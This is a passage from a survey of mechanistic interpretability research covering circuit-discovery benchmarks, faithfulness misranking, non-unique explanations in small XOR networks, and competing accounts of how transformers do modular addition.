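
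Tan and colleagues used the enlarged collection to train a network to recognise circuits. They trained it on 25 models with known circuits, and it then ranked the connections of 16 others with a median area under the curve of 0.946. The median was still 0.926 when they prevented the network from passing information between neighbouring connections, so it could rank most connections well from their own activations and gradients. The network may partly be recognising the effects of strict training, which makes components outside the circuit idle in a characteristic way. Language models may not show the same pattern, and Tan and colleagues limit their conclusions to models like those they tested.

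A similar doubt applies to *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (Yin, Wei and colleagues, 2026). Its method records activations on many inputs and uses regression to find which components predict later ones, without intervening on the network. On 16 of the planted circuits and the name task, it was about as accurate as attribution patching and needed much less computation. But the strictness loss pushes components outside the circuit to stay constant across the task's inputs, and a constant cannot help to predict anything. Correlations may therefore be better evidence of influence in these models than in a language model, where many components vary together without influencing each other.

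*Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) labels 163 components across 84 of InterpBench's circuits with descriptions of what each one does. With these labels, one can test whether a language model explains a component correctly, as well as whether a search method finds it.

### When the worse circuit gets the higher score

Search methods usually look for a circuit with high faithfulness, and researchers often judge the result by the same measure. Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, asked whether faithfulness correctly ranks two circuits of the same size. They used ten models from InterpBench and four tasks with previously published circuits. Three of the tasks were in GPT-2 small (completing names, choosing a later year and forming acronyms), and the fourth was completing Python documentation in a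 four-layer model.

They score the faithfulness of a circuit S by how close its output probabilities are to the full model's when an intervention replaces everything outside S:

F(S) = −(average KL divergence between the full model's and the circuit's output probabilities).

The KL divergence is zero when the two sets of probabilities are identical, so a higher F is better. Held-out behaviour, Q(S), is the share of answers on separate prompts for which the circuit agrees with the full model. For the task of choosing a later year, Q instead counts the chosen years that are later. Calculating Q always involves replacing signals from outside the circuit with signals from other prompts, whatever replacement is used for F.

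A pair of circuits B and W is misranked if

Q(B) > Q(W) but F(W) > F(B).

In other words, B reproduces the model's answers better on new prompts, but W gets the higher faithfulness score.

This can happen because F depends on probabilities and Q on answers. Suppose the full model chooses between two answers and gives the first a probability of 0.6 on each of two prompts. Circuit B gives it 0.51 on both, so it chooses the same answer as the model each time. Circuit W gives it 0.6 on one prompt and 0.49 on the other, so it matches the model's answer on only one. The average divergence is 0.016 for B and 0.012 for W, so W scores better on faithfulness.

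Before using any search method, Geng and colleagues altered each known circuit by removing some of its parts and adding the same number from outside it, which gave up to 180 altered circuits per task. When they used signals from other prompts as replacements, F misranked 4.4 to 7.8 percent of the pairs of altered circuits on the four language-model tasks and 0.7 to 16.3 percent on the ten planted tasks.

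Zero ablation did far more damage. F misranked 53 percent of pairs on the task of choosing a later year. On a planted task that swaps neighbouring elements, it misranked 70 percent, and held-out agreement fell by an average of 55 percentage points. Both error rates are worse than the 50 percent expected from random guessing. This is partly expected for the planted models, because their training used swaps between inputs, as Q does, and allowed components outside the circuit to supply constants that zero ablation removes.

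The researchers then ran four search methods 30 times on each task and made every method return circuits the same size as the known one. The table shows the percentage of misranked pairs among circuits from the same method.

| Method | Language models, other prompts | Language models, averages | Language models, zeros | Planted circuits, other prompts | Planted circuits, averages | Planted circuits, zeros |
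|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attribution patching | 15.9 | 23.1 | 44.1 | 7.2 | 10.8 | 29.5 |
| With integrated gradients | 24.4 | 46.2 | 37.6 | 2.5 | 2.4 | 5.7 |
| ACDC | 20.6 | 25.2 | 39.9 | 8.4 | 25.6 | 51.9 |
| Edge-level probing | 13.2 | 18.8 | 42.9 | 16.2 | 15.4 | 38.9 |

With signals from other prompts, the rates on the language-model tasks range from 13.2 to 24.4 percent. Two other common faithfulness scores gave similar overall rates, so the problem is not specific to KL divergence.

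A method can have a low misranking rate without finding good circuits, because ties never count as misranked. Integrated gradients produced many planted-task circuits with perfect or nearly perfect agreement, so there was little to misrank.

Most of the misrankings among discovered circuits are also small. The held-out test runs 100 prompts with three sets of replacement signals each, which gives 300 answers on a task with one answer per prompt. On the language-model tasks, with signals from other prompts, the median loss was 0.67 points, or two answers in 300. The loss was 5 points or more for only 36 of the 959 misranked pairs. A different set of test prompts might well reverse the order of many of these pairs. The large losses under zero ablation are much harder to attribute to chance.

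### Restoring part of the context

Geng and colleagues attribute the misrankings to what they call context distortion. A circuit's components normally receive signals from the rest of the network. Ablation replaces those signals with unfamiliar ones, and the circuit that performs best on them may not be the one that best reproduces the model's normal behaviour.

To test this, they selected 100 pairs of discovered circuits that F ranked in the wrong order on both the validation and the held-out prompts. The circuits in each pair differed by at least 0.5 points in held-out behaviour (3.36 on average). These two requirements removed some of the near-ties. For each pair, they restored some of the outside signals to their values in the intact model on the same prompt, left the circuits unchanged, and recalculated F.

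They grouped the outside connections by the component that receives them and tried restoring about 80, 40, 20, 10 and 5 percent of the groups, with ten random choices of groups at each level. When a choice corrected the order on the validation prompts, they tested it on the held-out prompts. For 96 of the 100 pairs, at least one choice corrected the order on both sets of prompts. For 60 pairs, restoring about 5 percent of the groups was enough, typically a single group with 17 connections.

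This shows that the order can depend on a small part of the context. It is weaker evidence that context distortion caused the original error, because the search made up to 50 attempts per pair. If each attempt had a 5 percent chance of reversing the order on both sets of prompts for some unrelated reason, 50 independent attempts would succeed at least once in 92 percent of cases. The real attempts were not independent, so this is only a rough guide, but the study has no matched random controls. A useful control would apply the same search to correctly ranked pairs and count how often it reverses them. Geng and colleagues also caution that restored signals may give the circuit information it could not have computed itself, so they offer the procedure as a diagnosis, not a better score.

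### Behaviour as the yardstick

In this study, a circuit counts as better if it behaves better on held-out data, regardless of how much of the planted circuit it contains. By this measure, the planted circuits are often worse than the discovered ones. On all ten InterpBench tasks, the circuits that integrated gradients found matched the full model's answers at least as often, on average, as the planted circuit did. One planted circuit, which reverses its input, matched the full model 97.8 percent of the time, while discovered circuits of the same size averaged 100 percent.

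The circuit sizes help explain how this is possible. To run a planted circuit in their test, Geng and colleagues had to keep every outgoing connection of each of its components. In the largest case, this increased the number of connections from the 30 listed to 587. A search method allowed 587 connections can replace some that matter little with others that help reproduce the output.

Geng and colleagues acknowledge that a circuit can match the model's answers without recovering its mechanism, and several circuits may do so equally well. Their results therefore show that faithfulness can be a poor guide to behaviour on new prompts, but not whether it is also a poor guide to the planted mechanism. Researchers could test this on the same ten models by comparing each circuit's faithfulness with the number of planted connections it contains.

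## Small Boolean networks in which every explanation can be checked

Geng and colleagues found circuits that reproduce a planted network's answers as well as the planted circuit does, but nobody can list all such circuits in a network of that size. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained networks small enough for a computer to check the candidate explanations one by one, to find out whether exactly one passes the usual tests. They call this property identifiability, after the statistical term for a model whose parameters the data can determine uniquely.

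The basic network has two inputs, two hidden layers of a few neurons each, and one output. It learns a logic gate such as XOR, which outputs 1 when exactly one of its inputs a and b is 1.

### Circuit first or algorithm first

Méloux and colleagues define an explanation as an algorithm and a mapping from the network's activations to the algorithm's variables. Researchers can start with either the algorithm or the mapping.

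A circuit-first search looks for a part of the network that gives the right answers on its own, then asks what its neurons compute. If the circuit S and the full network g run on the same n inputs,

circuit error = 1 − (number of inputs with S(x) = g(x)) / n.

XOR has four possible inputs, so a circuit that gets one of them wrong has an error of 1/4.

To interpret a perfect circuit, the researchers divide each neuron's activations into a range that stands for 0 and a range that stands for 1. This mapping τ is consistent if translating before a step of the computation gives the same result as translating after it:

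τ(network step(h)) = algorithm step(τ(h)),

where h is the set of activations that enter the step. For example, if two neurons stand for 1 and 0 and the next neuron is supposed to be their AND, its activation has to fall in the range for 0.

An algorithm-first search starts with a formula and looks for neurons that could hold its intermediate values. The test is interchange accuracy, the share of input pairs for which the formula and the network still give the same output after an interchange intervention on one variable. With four possible inputs, there are 16 pairs per variable.

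### XOR as two different formulas

One can write XOR as "(a or b) and not (a and b)" or as "(a and not b) or (b and not a)". The first formula has the intermediate values P and Q, and the second has R and S.

| a | b | P: a or b | Q: a and b | R: a and not b | S: b and not a | XOR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
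| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A network with three hidden units u, v and w can match both:

u = a, v = b, w = max(0, a + b − 1), y = u + v − 2w,

where an output y of at least 1/2 counts as 1. The intermediate values of both formulas are simple combinations of the same three units:

P = u + v − w and Q = w, so y = P − Q;

R = u − w and S = v − w, so y = R + S.

P − Q reaches 1/2 only when P is 1 and Q is 0, which is "P and not Q". R + S reaches 1/2 whenever R or S is 1, which is "R or S". Both formulas also hold for combinations of values that arise only in an intervention. On the input (1, 0), R is 1 and S is 0. If a researcher copies S = 1 from the input (0, 1) and leaves R and w unchanged, the output is 2, which counts as 1 and matches "R or S". If the researcher instead copies Q = 1 from (1, 1) and leaves P and u − v unchanged, the output is 0, which matches "P and not Q". Both formulas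 have an interchange accuracy of 100 percent.

These weights are hand-picked, but a network that reached them by training would pass the same tests. The second formula fits only if variables may share neurons, because R and S both depend on w. Méloux and colleagues assign each variable its own neurons, so under their rule only the first formula fits, with u and v together representing P. A search that allows any reversible linear mixture of neurons accepts both formulas. Sun and Toneva point out that, in general, such a change of coordinates always produces another equally faithful description.

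### How many explanations a trained network has

In one trained XOR network with three neurons in each hidden layer, Méloux and colleagues found 85 perfect circuits. These circuits had an average of 535.8 consistent interpretations each, for a total of 45,543. For the algorithm-first search, they tried only two formulas. Both fitted perfectly, and their variables could be placed in the network in 159 ways.

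Their full listing for one circuit in a second network helps explain such large numbers. One neuron's activation has three levels, which fall as the number of ones in the input rises from zero to two. With a cutoff at −0.003 the neuron stands for "not both", and with a cutoff at 0.321 it stands for "neither". A variable for the number of ones would describe the neuron better, but the search allowed only variables with two values.

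Other interpretations differ only on cases that never occur. Whenever "neither" is true, "not both" is also true, so a later neuron that reads these two values never receives a 1 for "neither" with a 0 for "not both". Two gates that differ only in their output for that combination are therefore both consistent interpretations of the neuron. An interchange intervention could create the combination and might show which gate is right.

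For this second network, the researchers tested 56 ways of writing XOR, and four had perfect interchange accuracy. All four use "a or b" and "a and b" or their negations. The formula "(a and not b) or (b and not a)" is not among them. The four are similar, since two use the same neurons and differ only in which activations they label 0 or 1, and the other two add a redundant step. The difference in location is more substantial, since either of two neurons can stand for "a or b".

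The number of explanations grows quickly with the size of the network. With two neurons per hidden layer, the median number of explanations was 38 for the circuit-first search and 8 for the algorithm-first search. With five, the medians were 910,000 and 3,700. Fewer than 2 percent of the networks had exactly one perfect placement of an algorithm, and none had exactly one interpreted circuit. Changes in training helped only a little.

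| Change in training | Effect on the number of explanations |
|---|---|
| Several gates at once | Fewer in both searches, up to four gates |
| Much lower final loss | Slightly fewer algorithms, but as many placements for each |
| Noise added to the inputs | Average number of circuits falls from 52.3 to 28.6, but interpretations rise from 107,000 to 285,000 |
| Some inputs much more common than others | More circuits, with fewer interpretations each |

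The researchers concede that language models may behave differently, but say that someone would then have to show why the problem disappears. So far, the problem has persisted in language models. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) tests every subset of selected groups of neurons in language models from three families. More than one subset often works on questions where a model is unsure, and less often on questions where it is confident. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) proves that a task can have several faithful circuits with little overlap. Even thirty components have more than a billion subsets, so many subsets will make nearly the same total contribution to the output. If the leading answer is well ahead, the small differences between these subsets don't change it.

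### When the answer key has a rival

Suppose a designer plants the first XOR formula in the three-unit network, and an interpretability method returns the second. A benchmark would mark the method wrong, even though the second formula passes every interchange test that the first passes. Interchange training, as in InterpBench, makes the planted description pass these tests, but other descriptions can pass them too. Researchers should run such an answer through the same tests before counting it as an error. An answer key that lists only the units involved avoids this problem, because both formulas use all three.

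The designer's intention alone cannot make the planted formula the true one, because another designer could have started from R and S and arrived at the same weights. The two networks would be identical, so their computation could not make one formula true of the first network and the other true of the second.

Causal structure is a better candidate, but it depends on which mappings are allowed. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove that, under fairly weak assumptions, every network matches every algorithm if the mapping can be any reversible function. They reached 100 percent interchange accuracy on a name-completion task in language models with random weights, which cannot do the task.

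That proof no longer applies if the search is restricted to linear mappings, but *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) shows that the search can still find false matches. Its example is a language model with an extra neuron that records the gender of a sentence's subject and has no effect on anything. Elsewhere in the same layer, some direction determines whether the next verb is singular or plural. The neuron might be −1 for "man" and +1 for "woman", and the verb direction −0.5 for singular and +0.5 for plural. Copying the activation along the diagonal between the two, from a sentence about a woman into one about a man, would then add 1 to both. The verb direction would move from −0.5 to +0.5, changing "is" to "are", so gender would seem to control the verb.

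The model's ordinary outputs would show that this particular rule is false, since the model still writes "is" after "the woman". But the researchers also found false features of this kind in real experiments on grammatical agreement and two-digit addition. They conclude that a correct description must match the network under intervention, but that a match does not prove the description correct.

Simplicity doesn't determine which XOR formula is the better explanation. The first formula has four operations and the second has five, but both have three if "and not" counts as one. Méloux and colleagues also found that preferring simpler or sparser explanations did not single one out. In larger tasks, new inputs can decide between two descriptions, which may agree on familiar inputs but differ on longer or more unusual ones. XOR has only four possible inputs, and the formulas agree on all of them.

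Whether the planted formula is the right answer therefore depends on which mappings and tests a benchmark permits. The benchmark should publish the permitted mappings and tests along with its answer key.

### Do the differences matter?

Méloux and colleagues consider the reply that an explanation need only predict what the network does and help people control it. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes this view and treats explanations as simplified models built to answer a stated set of questions. On this view, two equally accurate explanations can still differ in usefulness. For example, someone who wants the XOR network to ignore the input (1, 0) but still respond to (0, 1) can hold R at zero, whereas the first formula has no variable that would do this.

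Another reply is that the competing circuits may be interchangeable. Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, ran ACDC on five language models that had to repeat earlier text, using common words in some runs and rare words in others. The 75 resulting circuits had different connections, but connections found only with rare words also helped with common ones, and vice versa. In all but the smallest model, a shared core recovered at least 99 percent of the circuits' performance. The researchers also trained small transformers to follow one of two rules depending on a cue. Their tests detected that difference, which shows that the tests can detect separate mechanisms.

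In *Explanation Multiplicity*, Mahale (2026) found much less agreement when he varied the analyst's choices instead of the words. He searched for GPT-2's name circuit using thousands of combinations of published settings, then used a fixed program to turn each circuit into the kind of statement that EU law might require from a provider. Two randomly chosen analyses produced different statements 73.2 percent of the time. The most common statement placed the behaviour in early layers, and the second most common placed it in late layers.

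Part of this disagreement comes from comparing circuits of very different sizes. A third of the circuits had only ten of the model's 32,491 connections, so they are very unlikely to be complete explanations. When Mahale compared circuits of equal size and looked only at the layers they pointed to, the disagreement fell to 27.1 percent. This is lower than the 38.2 percent for random circuits, but still high for two auditors who examine the same model.

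His result and that of Bayat Makou and colleagues can both be right, because one method may find interchangeable circuits on different inputs while different settings lead to circuits that are not interchangeable. Such instability does not prove that the explanation is unidentifiable. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025) points out that some of it may come from limited data or rough approximations, which better methods could reduce. A failure of identifiability would remain even with unlimited data.

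Even the measured overlap between two circuits can be an artefact of how tied scores are ordered. Sheng and Fu (2026), in *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, compared two transformers trained to write steps of short logical proofs. They listed the ten most important attention heads in each and divided the number of heads on both lists by the number on either. The result was 0.666, which suggests a largely shared circuit. But many heads had tied scores, and the program always listed tied heads in the same order. When they broke ties at random, the overlap fell to 0.028.

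### Circuits with guarantees

Stricter criteria can rule out some rival explanations. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026) uses software that proves a property for a whole continuous range of values, where ordinary tests only sample a few. It can prove that a circuit stays close to the full network under every small change to the input, or for all values the rest of the network can take within a given range. On four image tasks, 9.5 to 46.5 percent of circuits found by sampling stayed close under every small input change. All the circuits found with the proofs did, and they were only slightly larger. However, a search with proofs took about 50 minutes on CIFAR-10 instead of a fraction of a second, and the method is so far limited to small image networks.

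The second kind of proof would resolve the earlier example of two units that do the same job, where y = min(1, a + b). A circuit with only unit A passes when B is fixed at zero, but fails when B can take a value from another input that switches the output on, so only the circuit with both units meets this standard. The proof cannot distinguish between the two XOR formulas, because they use the same units and differ only in how those units are interpreted.

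Hadad and colleagues also show that "minimal" has several meanings. In one of their examples, a network computes x<sub>2</sub>. One of its nodes equals x<sub>2</sub> and is a complete circuit by itself. Two other nodes, x<sub>1</sub> and "x<sub>1</sub> XOR x<sub>2</sub>", form a second circuit, because combining them by XOR also gives x<sub>2</sub>. Both circuits are minimal in the sense that no node can be removed, but only the first is the smallest possible.

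In *Certified Circuits*, Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026) address a different weakness, that a circuit may change when researchers use slightly different examples to find it. They repeat the search 1,000 times on random subsets of the examples and keep only the components that almost every search selects. They can guarantee, with 99.9 percent confidence, that these components would stay the same after a limited number of changes to the examples (one change in their main image experiments). The guarantee applies to one search method at a time, so another method may produce a different circuit that is just as stable.

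For ImageNet classes, the certified circuits kept about 34 percent of the components and classified 95 percent of images correctly. Ordinary circuits kept 70 percent of the components and classified 83 percent correctly. But each circuit was tested only on images of its own class, so a circuit that always output that class would have scored 100 percent. On a set of unusually difficult photographs, the certified circuits scored 94 percent and the full network 7 percent, so the circuits did not reproduce the network's behaviour on these photographs.

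## Modular addition and the programs extracted from trained transformers

Researchers have also worked out whole algorithms from transformers trained in the ordinary way, with no algorithm planted in them. The best-studied case is modular addition, where the answer is the remainder after dividing a sum by a fixed number, the modulus. With modulus 12 this is clock arithmetic, so three hours after 10 o'clock is 1 o'clock. Several groups have described how small transformers do modular addition, but their descriptions disagree, which matters to anyone who wants to check interpretability methods against the algorithms in these networks.

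### Adding by rotating

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer to add two numbers, a and b, modulo 113. The model gives a score to each possible answer c. They trained it on 30 percent of the 12,769 possible pairs. It soon memorised those pairs but got the others right only after about 10,000 passes through the training data, a delay known as grokking.

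According to Nanda and colleagues, the trained network places each number on a circle. With modulus P, the number a sits at the angle wa, where w = 2πk/P and the whole number k is the frequency. The network stores the point's coordinates, cos(wa) and sin(wa). It then adds the angles of a and b by multiplying coordinates:

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb),

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa) cos(wb) + cos(wa) sin(wb).

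Finally, it compares the new angle with that of every candidate c and adds up the results over several frequencies. Apart from a weight for each frequency,

score(c) = Σ<sub>k</sub> cos(w<sub>k</sub>(a + b − c)).

Each cosine reaches its maximum of 1 when c is the right answer. With modulus 5, for example, the right answer for 3 + 4 is 2, the remainder when 7 is divided by 5.

| Candidate c | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
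|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency 1 | −0.81 | 0.31 | 1 | 0.31 | −0.81 |
| Frequency 2 | 0.31 | −0.81 | 1 | −0.81 | 0.31 |
| Sum | −0.5 | −0.5 | 2 | −0.5 | −0.5 |

One frequency is enough to pick the right answer here, but adding the second increases the gap between its score and the next-highest score from 0.69 to 2.5. With modulus 113 and a single frequency, the right answer scores 1 and the next-highest scores 0.998, so a network that used only one frequency would have almost no margin for error.

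### Evidence from weights, activations and ablations

Nanda and colleagues first examined the weights. They applied a Fourier transform, which splits a pattern into waves, to the vectors that represent the input numbers and found only six sizeable frequencies. Later parts of the network use five of them: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. The weights from the MLP neurons to the scores consist almost entirely of ten waves, a cosine and a sine for each of the five frequencies.

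The activations fit the trigonometric identities closely. For frequency 14, the combination of neurons that feeds the cosine wave came to

44.6 cos(wa) cos(wb) − 43.6 sin(wa) sin(wb),

where the identity requires two coefficients of equal size. For all ten waves, the predicted function explained 93 to 98 percent of the variance. The formula for the scores explained 95 percent.

Ablation tests supported this account. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the scores made the network clearly worse, while removing everything else reduced its loss by 70 percent. Removing the ten waves' directions from the neurons' activations raised the loss to 5.27, which is worse than the 4.73 from giving all 113 answers equal probability.

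### A second algorithm on the same circles

In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained similar networks with modulus 59. They called the method above the Clock and found that it did not fit a transformer whose attention was fixed to give both inputs equal weight. Such a network cannot use attention to multiply coordinates. They concluded that it uses another method, which they named the Pizza.

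The Pizza also starts with numbers on a circle, but it takes the midpoint between the two points. The midpoint is

cos(w(a − b)/2) · (cos(w(a + b)/2), sin(w(a + b)/2)).

Its direction depends on the sum and its distance from the centre on the difference. With modulus 5 and frequency 1, these are the midpoints for three pairs whose answer is 2:

| Pair | Direction of midpoint | Distance from centre | Pizza score for the right answer | Clock score for the right answer |
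|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1 | 72° | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 and 4 | 252° | 0.81 | 0.81 | 1 |
| 0 and 2 | 72° | 0.31 | 0.31 | 1 |

The three midpoints lie on one line through the centre, though not all on the same side. The network therefore has to ignore the side, which it can do with absolute values. These are easy for neurons that set negative numbers to zero, because |x| = max(0, x) + max(0, −x). The approximation |cos t| − |sin t| ≈ cos 2t then turns the half-angle w(a + b)/2 into the full angle. The resulting score is

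|cos(w(a − b)/2)| · cos(w(a + b − c)),

which is the Clock score times a factor that depends on how far apart the inputs are.

That factor is the method's weakness. On a 12-hour clock face, 1 and 7 are opposite each other, and so are 2 and 8, so both pairs have their midpoint at the centre although their sums differ. A Pizza network needs several circles with different frequencies, so that pairs far apart on one circle are closer on another.

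Zhong and colleagues used two measurements to distinguish the Pizza algorithm from the Clock. Gradient symmetricity compares how a score responds to small changes in the vector for a and in the vector for b. The responses are the same in the Pizza, which uses only the sum of the two vectors, but generally differ in the Clock, which multiplies the coordinates of a by those of b. Distance irrelevance is the variation in the right answers' scores among pairs with the same difference a − b, divided by the variation over all pairs. A low value means that the difference largely determines the score, as in the Pizza.

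| Measurement | Fixed attention (Pizza) | Ordinary attention (Clock) |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient symmetricity | 99.37% | 33.36% |
| Distance irrelevance | 0.17 | 0.85 |
| Accuracy with only three circles kept | 91.4% | 100% |

When the researchers mixed fixed and ordinary attention in varying proportions, networks switched fairly sharply from Pizza to Clock as the share of ordinary attention grew. Wider networks needed a larger share to switch.

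### The risk of finding what one expects

Much of the evidence for the Clock would also turn up in a Pizza network, including the circles, the small number of frequencies and the damage from removing one of them. Even the Clock's formula for the scores would fit fairly well. If f is the Pizza's extra factor, the best multiple of the Clock formula explains this share of the variance in a pure Pizza's scores:

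(average of f)² / (average of f²) = (2/π)² / (1/2) = 8/π² ≈ 81%.

In the network with fixed attention, Zhong and colleagues kept one circle at a time and found that the Clock formula explained about 75 percent of the variance and the Pizza formula 99 percent. Someone who knew only the Clock might have accepted 75 percent as a good fit with some noise. The 95 percent that Nanda and colleagues found is more than a pure Pizza could produce, so it favours the Clock as a description of their network's scores.

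Both algorithms may also be unrepresentative. Only 34 percent of the one-layer transformers that Zhong and colleagues trained had clean circles, as did 6 to 12 percent of those with two to four layers. The main comparison leaves out the rest, some of which arranged the numbers along a line or a three-dimensional curve. How those networks add is largely unexplained.

In *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) dispute that there are two algorithms. They took one Clock and one Pizza network published by Zhong and colleagues and examined all the neurons of one frequency together, just before negative values are set to zero. In both networks, the activations formed the flat disc expected from the Pizza algorithm. Hundreds of newly trained networks gave similar results, and the researchers conclude that the Clock does not arise naturally.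 They also found that neither of Zhong and colleagues' measurements always separates the two types of network. But their statistics still show a very strong difference in gradient symmetricity, so the two types are not interchangeable in every respect.

Part of the disagreement is about what counts as the same algorithm. McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, treat the Clock and the Pizza as two implementations of one strategy. It resembles the Chinese remainder theorem, which identifies a number from its remainders. For example, the only number below 91 that leaves remainder 3 when divided by 7 and remainder 10 when divided by 13 is 10. In the network, each frequency narrows the answer down to a set of similar candidates, and a few frequencies together single it out. The Clock and the Pizza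 may still count as different algorithms when described in terms of multiplications and absolute values.

Researchers who expect one algorithm can also miss the one a network actually uses. Transformers learn modular multiplication too, but earlier researchers had found all frequencies mixed together in them and no clear method. According to *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026), this was because they had used the Fourier transform that suits addition. With modulus 5, every number from 1 to 4 is a power of 2: 1 = 2⁰, 2 = 2¹, 4 = 2² and 3 = 2³. To multiply 3 by 4, one adds the exponents 3 and 2 to get 5. Exponents repeat every 4, so 5 is equivalent to 1, and the answer is 2¹ = 2. Sorting the numbers by exponent showed that the network used a few clean frequencies and reduced multiplication to addition.

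Two teams reported different algorithms for the same kind of network on another task, combining two reorderings of five objects into one. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) describes an algorithm that extends the idea of adding rotations, with matrices in place of angles. Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, recreated the experiment and found neurons that mostly test simpler facts, such as whether the combined reordering puts a given object in a given place. Twenty-five such facts identify any reordering of five objects. Stander, Yu and colleagues write that even here it is "incredibly difficult to do interpretability research and be confident about one's conclusions".

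### Rewriting a transformer as a program

Researchers can rely less on guesses by translating the whole network first and simplifying the result afterwards. Xinting Huang, Aleksandra Bakalova and colleagues do this in *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, translating into a dialect of RASP, the language that Tracr compiles into weights.

The first step is exact if a fixed linear operation can replace the network's layer normalisation. Every route that information can take through the attention heads becomes a variable in the program, measured where possible in readable units such as tokens and positions. Because the number of routes grows exponentially with depth, the program is usually far too long to read. The program for a four-layer transformer with four heads per layer that finds the most frequent character in a string had 16,201,616 lines.

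In the second step, the researchers simplify the program by training switches that turn off as many inputs to each operation as possible while keeping the output close to the original. They then try replacing the remaining operations with entries from a library of simple ones, such as "select the previous position". For the task of finding the most frequent character, three lines remained: count the tokens, use the counts as scores, and turn the scores into a prediction. The program from a one-layer network for the same task started with 56 lines and ended up equivalent to this one.

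A slightly longer example copies a string with no repeated letters. Suppose the input is "c a b" followed by a separator, and the network has already written "c a".

| | start | 1 | 2 | 3 | separator | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token | start | c | a | b | separator | c | a |
| Previous token | none | start | c | a | b | separator | c |

The program first stores the previous token at every position, as in the last row. It then takes the current token, "a", finds the position whose previous token is "a", and outputs the token there, "b". Special rules for the markers produce the first letter and the end of the string. Researchers had already proposed this mechanism, called an induction head, for copying in transformers, but the method found it automatically.

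Some of the programs were less predictable. In one for nested brackets up to four deep, the network averages over everything so far, which gives only the proportions of opening and closing brackets. To recover the depth, it uses the start marker, which occurs exactly once. Another opening bracket is allowed while

(opening brackets) − (closing brackets) < 4 × (start markers),

and this comparison works equally well with proportions. For depths of 2 and 12, the networks had learned more complicated variants that give opening and closing brackets different weights.

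### Which networks yield a short program

Huang and colleagues trained their networks on inputs of up to about 50 tokens and tested them on inputs of 51 to 150 tokens. They counted an extraction as successful if the program matched the network's predictions at every position that mattered on at least 90 percent of inputs of up to 150 tokens.

| | Networks that handle longer inputs | Networks that do not |
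|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic tasks, such as sorting and copying | 8 of 8 | 0 of 3 |
| Formal languages, such as nested brackets | 9 of 14 | 0 of 3 |

The researchers take this as evidence that transformers which generalise to longer inputs often do so because they contain a short program. But the test accounts for part of the contrast with networks that fail on longer inputs, because a program must reproduce a network's errors to pass. When the researchers compared programs and networks only on the training lengths, they could extract programs from some of the networks that had failed on longer inputs, though not from others. So some of these networks seem to follow a short program at those lengths.

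The method found no program for five of the languages on which the transformers generalised. It can miss a short program if layer normalisation is not close to linear, as happened with brackets up to three deep, or if an MLP layer's computation doesn't split into separate parts.

Even a successful program is only partly a translation of the network, because the researchers refit some MLP operations and matrices during simplification until the outputs match. The refitted lines may produce the right output in a way the network does not. The researchers could measure how often this happens by running the method on transformers with a planted program, such as those in InterpBench.

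### Comparing networks without interpreting them first

Researchers may not need to extract a program from a trained network if they have another network whose algorithm they know. Sun and Toneva propose a test of whether two networks share an interpretation. They start from the principle that two interpretations are equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other.

In practice, they make variants of each network by changing components outside its circuit, which should leave its algorithm intact. They then ask whether network 1 resembles its own variant more than it resembles network 2, and the same for network 2. Resemblance here means how well a linear map can turn one network's activations into the other's. If the two networks share an algorithm, each comparison should be a coin toss. With s the number of times a network is closer to its own variant in n rounds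 of two comparisons, the score is

congruity = 1 − |s/n − 1|.

Over 100 rounds, the congruity would be 0.9 if a network was closer to its own variant in 110 of 200 comparisons, and 0.1 if it was closer in 190.

To calibrate the congruity score, Sun and Toneva wrote six RASP programs that check whether ten numbers are a reordering of 1 to 10. Four sort the numbers first and two count them. They trained 100 networks for each program using InterpBench's method. Networks with the same program had high congruity. Average congruity was 0.43 within the group of sorting programs and 0.01 between sorting and counting programs, so the score also reflects how closely two algorithms are related.

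They then compared how GPT-2 models and Pythia, another family of language models, complete names. Earlier studies had found a different circuit in each family. Congruity averaged 0.73 among the GPT-2 models, 0.92 among the Pythia models, and 0.13 between the two families, although two Pythia models were unexpectedly close to GPT-2 models.

The calibration networks could help identify the algorithm of an ordinarily trained network. A researcher could train a new network to recognise reorderings and compute its congruity with each of the six planted designs. A high score for one design would point to that algorithm, while low scores for all six would suggest an algorithm that nobody had thought of. Researchers could do the same for modular addition with hand-built Clock and Pizza networks.

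Sun and Toneva have not run this comparison, and it has a confound. All the planted networks come from the same unusual training method, so an ordinary network might differ from them for that reason alone. Planting the same programs by a second method would show how much the training method matters. The test also requires knowing which components lie outside the circuit. For GPT-2 and Pythia, this came from earlier circuit studies, so errors in those studies could affect the score. The choice of circuit may also affect it, since several circuits can be equally faithful, as in the small Boolean networks.

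### When a recovered algorithm can be an answer key

Suppose someone tests a new interpretability method on modular multiplication and uses the older analysis, with its mixture of all frequencies, as the answer key. A method based on the same Fourier transform would match the key, while one that found the exponents would be marked wrong. The test can't detect an error that is also in the key, so the key needs evidence from something other than the method under test.

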